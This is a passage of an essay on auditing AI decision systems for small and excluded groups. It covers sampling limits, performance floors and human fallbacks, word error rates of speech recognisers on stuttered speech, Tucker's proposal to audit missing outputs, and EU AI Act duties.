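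Suppose the system must give a correct result to at least 60 per cent of every group. With only 20 farm workers, anything from 8 to 16 correct results would leave the question open, because the confidence interval would include 60 per cent. If the system got only half of farm workers' results right, a test on 20 of them would show the failure about 13 per cent of the time. A rule that approves a system unless a test proves it inadequate therefore gives small groups little protection. But a rule that requires proof of success could block a good system because too few people had tested it.

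The best solution is to recruit more people from the group. Estimating a rate near 70 per cent to within 5 points takes about 320 people. If farm workers are 0.2 per cent of applicants, a random sample would need about 160,000 applicants to include that many, so recruiting farm workers directly would be much cheaper.

Testing many small groups can also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 people from each of 20 groups, and the system is right 70 per cent of the time for every group, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one group will score 50 per cent or less through bad luck. An auditor who finds a poor result should test that group again with new people before concluding that the system fails it.

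Recording the same few people many times doesn't solve the problem. The severe category in the TORGO test had 284 recordings but only four speakers, and recordings of one person tend to resemble each other. A standard correction is

*effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

where *n* is the number of recordings, *m* is the number per speaker, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same speaker. With 71 recordings each and a correlation of 0.3, the 284 recordings are worth about 13 independent ones.

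### A floor for the worst group, and a test of the fallback

A company can require a system to reach a minimum score for its worst-served group before release. If the minimum were 60 per cent correct results per applicant, the loan system would fail because it scores 28 per cent for applicants with thin records, even though its average is 91 per cent. The company would then have to improve the system or find another way to serve those applicants.

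One option is to send the 600 people without an output to a member of staff. If staff got 80 per cent of these cases right, another 480 people would get a correct result, raising the share of people with thin records who do from 28 to 76 per cent. If the review took so long that half of the 600 gave up, the share would reach 52 per cent. Many companies can truthfully say that a human will review difficult cases, so an audit has to check how long people wait, how many drop out and how often the reviewer is right. The audit should include real applicants, because simulated customers are often easier to serve.

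Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published the voluntary standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* in December 2025. The standard requires such fallbacks to have "equivalent availability, timeliness, cost and convenience". Organisations that follow it must also report results for disabled people separately and make their systems perform comparably for disabled people and others. Jutta Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the standard.

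The standard uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. It says representing disabled people in proportion to their numbers cannot fix this, so organisations must not subject them to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative. The wheelchair user in Treviranus's talk, who travels backwards, illustrates why these protections might be necessary. But the standard goes too far when it defines statistical reasoning as inaccurate or wrong for people who are not average. In the first Speech Accessibility Project challenge, for example, the best recognisers made fewer errors for people with ALS than for people with Parkinson's disease, although the ALS group was much smaller.

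Requiring comparable performance can also be unrealistic. Banning dictation software until it works equally well for people with severe dysarthria would deprive everyone else of it without helping those speakers. A strict performance minimum might lead a company to declare these speakers outside the product's operating limits, which would remove them from the audit.

A minimum standard for each group is easier to justify when a system replaces a service people already depend on, such as a benefits office or a staffed telephone line. The standard could then be that no group gets worse service than before. For an optional product, publishing the results for each group may be enough.

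### Words spoken or words intended

All of these measures depend on what counts as a correct result. Someone who stutters and says "I I want to uhmm go" may want a phone to write "I want to go". A speech therapist would want the transcript to keep the repetition and hesitation, because they help show how severe the stutter is and which words cause trouble.

Toyin and colleagues ran eleven publicly available recognisers on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter. They scored each transcript twice, once against the words the person intended and once against everything the person said. The table shows word error rates for the six most accurate recognisers.

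| Recogniser | Words intended | Rank | Words spoken | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% | 3 | 28.3% | 6 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6% | 4 | 25.5% | 4 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | 30.8% | 6 | 28.1% | 5 |

The CTC model is the best choice for the therapist, but someone dictating a letter would get about twice as many errors from it as from Canary. Toyin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models produce text. Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already output, so they tend to smooth repetitions into an ordinary sentence. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps more of the repetitions. NVIDIA trained most of its models on the same data, which supports this explanation. But FastConformer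 also uses CTC and did equally well on both measures.

The choice of measure matters mainly when picking among the best recognisers. The same six models ranked highest on both measures, and the correlation between the two full rankings is 0.86.

Smoothing can also go wrong. One speaker who meant "I had therapy" repeated parts of the phrase, and Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The best model on each measure did worst on repetitions of part of a syllable or of several syllables at once. It did best on drawn-out sounds, probably because they leave the word intact.

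No single score reliably separates harmless errors from serious ones. Whisper's transcript "20 percent environmental" counted as one-third wrong because the correct transcript spelled out "twenty". But an automatic measure of meaning gave "your your bullet" 0.84 out of 1 as a transcript of "you're a bully".

Toyin and colleagues recommend that developers of dictation software count word errors against the words the speaker intended and also report a measure of meaning. For clinical tools, they recommend counting errors against the words actually spoken. They reviewed work from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one study that evaluated both kinds of transcript. Their results cover only English interviews, but following their advice to say which kind of transcript a test used would take researchers almost no effort.

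### Tucker's proposal

Tucker wants fairness audits and laws to cover missing outputs as well as biased ones. She argues that algorithmic exclusion, her term for the harm done when a system has too little data about a person, deserves the same attention as bias and discrimination. An audit that examines only the outputs a system produces will miss this harm, even if most of the people without outputs are poor.

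Tucker's main example is the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, an American bill from 2023. It would require federal agencies that use or oversee AI to have a civil rights office that works on "bias, discrimination, and other harms". She would add "exclusion" to that list and "representation audits" to the bill, to find out who may lack the data a system needs. She proposes similar changes to the EU's AI Act. A second American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, does not address exclusion either, and neither bill had become law when she wrote.

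She also suggests that people who ask a credit agency to explain a decision should learn which missing data, such as their housing history, might have changed it. This would be cheap, and a tenant could use the information to decide whether to pay to report rent. But nobody could promise that the missing records would have led to a better decision.

Tucker says the proposal would also help new immigrants and survivors of domestic violence who use an alias, but she deliberately does not recommend what should happen once an audit finds exclusion. This makes the proposal easier to adopt but limits what it can achieve, since a company could publish a coverage figure of 40 per cent every year and change nothing.

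### Objections to counting missing outputs

Companies might respond by collecting data on people who would rather avoid it. Tucker would exempt people who choose to leave no records, but a blank entry in a log doesn't show why the data are missing. One applicant may have no smartphone because it costs too much, and another because it can track them. Asking them why would mean collecting more private information. It would be simpler to count every missing output without requiring the company to fill the gap. Even then, buying more personal data might be the cheapest way for a company to improve its coverage.

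Tucker expects the cost to be modest, because companies would only have to document failures that already happen, and many already look for sparse data to improve their systems. This is convincing for coverage, but measuring accuracy by group costs more because someone has to recruit people and establish the right answers. Tucker adds that finding exclusion early could save companies from lawsuits, but people who never learn that the system gave no output are unlikely to sue.

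Companies might also produce bad predictions to avoid reporting missing ones. Tucker accepts that this could happen, but replies that a bad output at least gives auditors something to analyse, and that companies can currently escape checks on quality by producing no output. This is a reasonable point about auditing, though a bad prediction may leave the person concerned much worse off than no prediction. Robodebt would have scored well on coverage, because income averaging let it calculate a debt without knowing when people had earned their money.

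Reporting accuracy alongside coverage would expose much of this behaviour. If the loan system guessed the 600 missing results, its coverage of people with thin records would rise from 40 to 100 per cent, but its accuracy for them would fall from 70 to 61 per cent. Auditors could also separately count outputs that rely on an estimated input. In Robodebt, this count would have drawn attention to the averaging before anyone checked whether the debts were correct.

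Some people are better off if a system knows nothing about them. Tucker's examples include Palantir's case-management system, which helps American immigration officers find undocumented people. She would apply her proposal only where a prediction improves the person's welfare, but it is often impossible to know in advance whether it will. A credit score may help one applicant get a loan but lead a lender to refuse another. An audit of a policing system could cause harm by showing officers which people they were missing.

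A clearer rule would require the count where people apply for something, such as a loan, a job or a benefit, but not where officials look for people to punish or remove. Fraud checks on benefit claims would still be hard to classify, because the same system may both pay people and investigate them.

### Legal duties to test for exclusion

The EU's AI Act contains duties that come close to what Tucker wants, but they do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit, recruitment and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

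Most high-risk systems in use before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Once the duties apply, companies will have to report some results by group. In the European Commission's current text, Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. Annex IV requires technical documentation that includes the system's accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on and explains why the chosen measures are suitable.

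Neither provision mentions coverage or missing outputs. The maker of the loan system could report accuracy of 98 per cent for full records and 70 per cent for thin ones, without mentioning that 600 people got no output. A regulator might reasonably treat those refusals as one of the "limitations of performance" that Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, but the wording leaves room for argument. The instructions also go to the organisation using the system, so applicants may never see them.

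Article 10 requires companies to identify gaps, but only in the datasets they use to build and test a system. This would cover a shortage of examples from casual workers, but not one worker's missing payslips. The article also requires companies to look for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which could help catch feedback loops.

The July amendments removed one obstacle to breaking down results by disability. Health data have special protection in European law, and the original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments extended that legal basis to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A company that makes dictation software could therefore have a legal basis for checking how well it works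 for people with dysarthria, although the Act probably doesn't class ordinary dictation as high-risk and so wouldn't require the check.

Some of the closest equivalents elsewhere are only recommendations. The Canadian standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. In the United States, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the federal standards agency NIST, covers the identity checks that can shut people out of online services. The latest version added continuous evaluation measures, but only as recommendations.

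Tucker's changes to the EU Act would make companies assess the risk of missing data and missing outputs, and include both in human oversight. For the loan system, the company would then have to document that 60 per cent of applicants with thin records might get no output.
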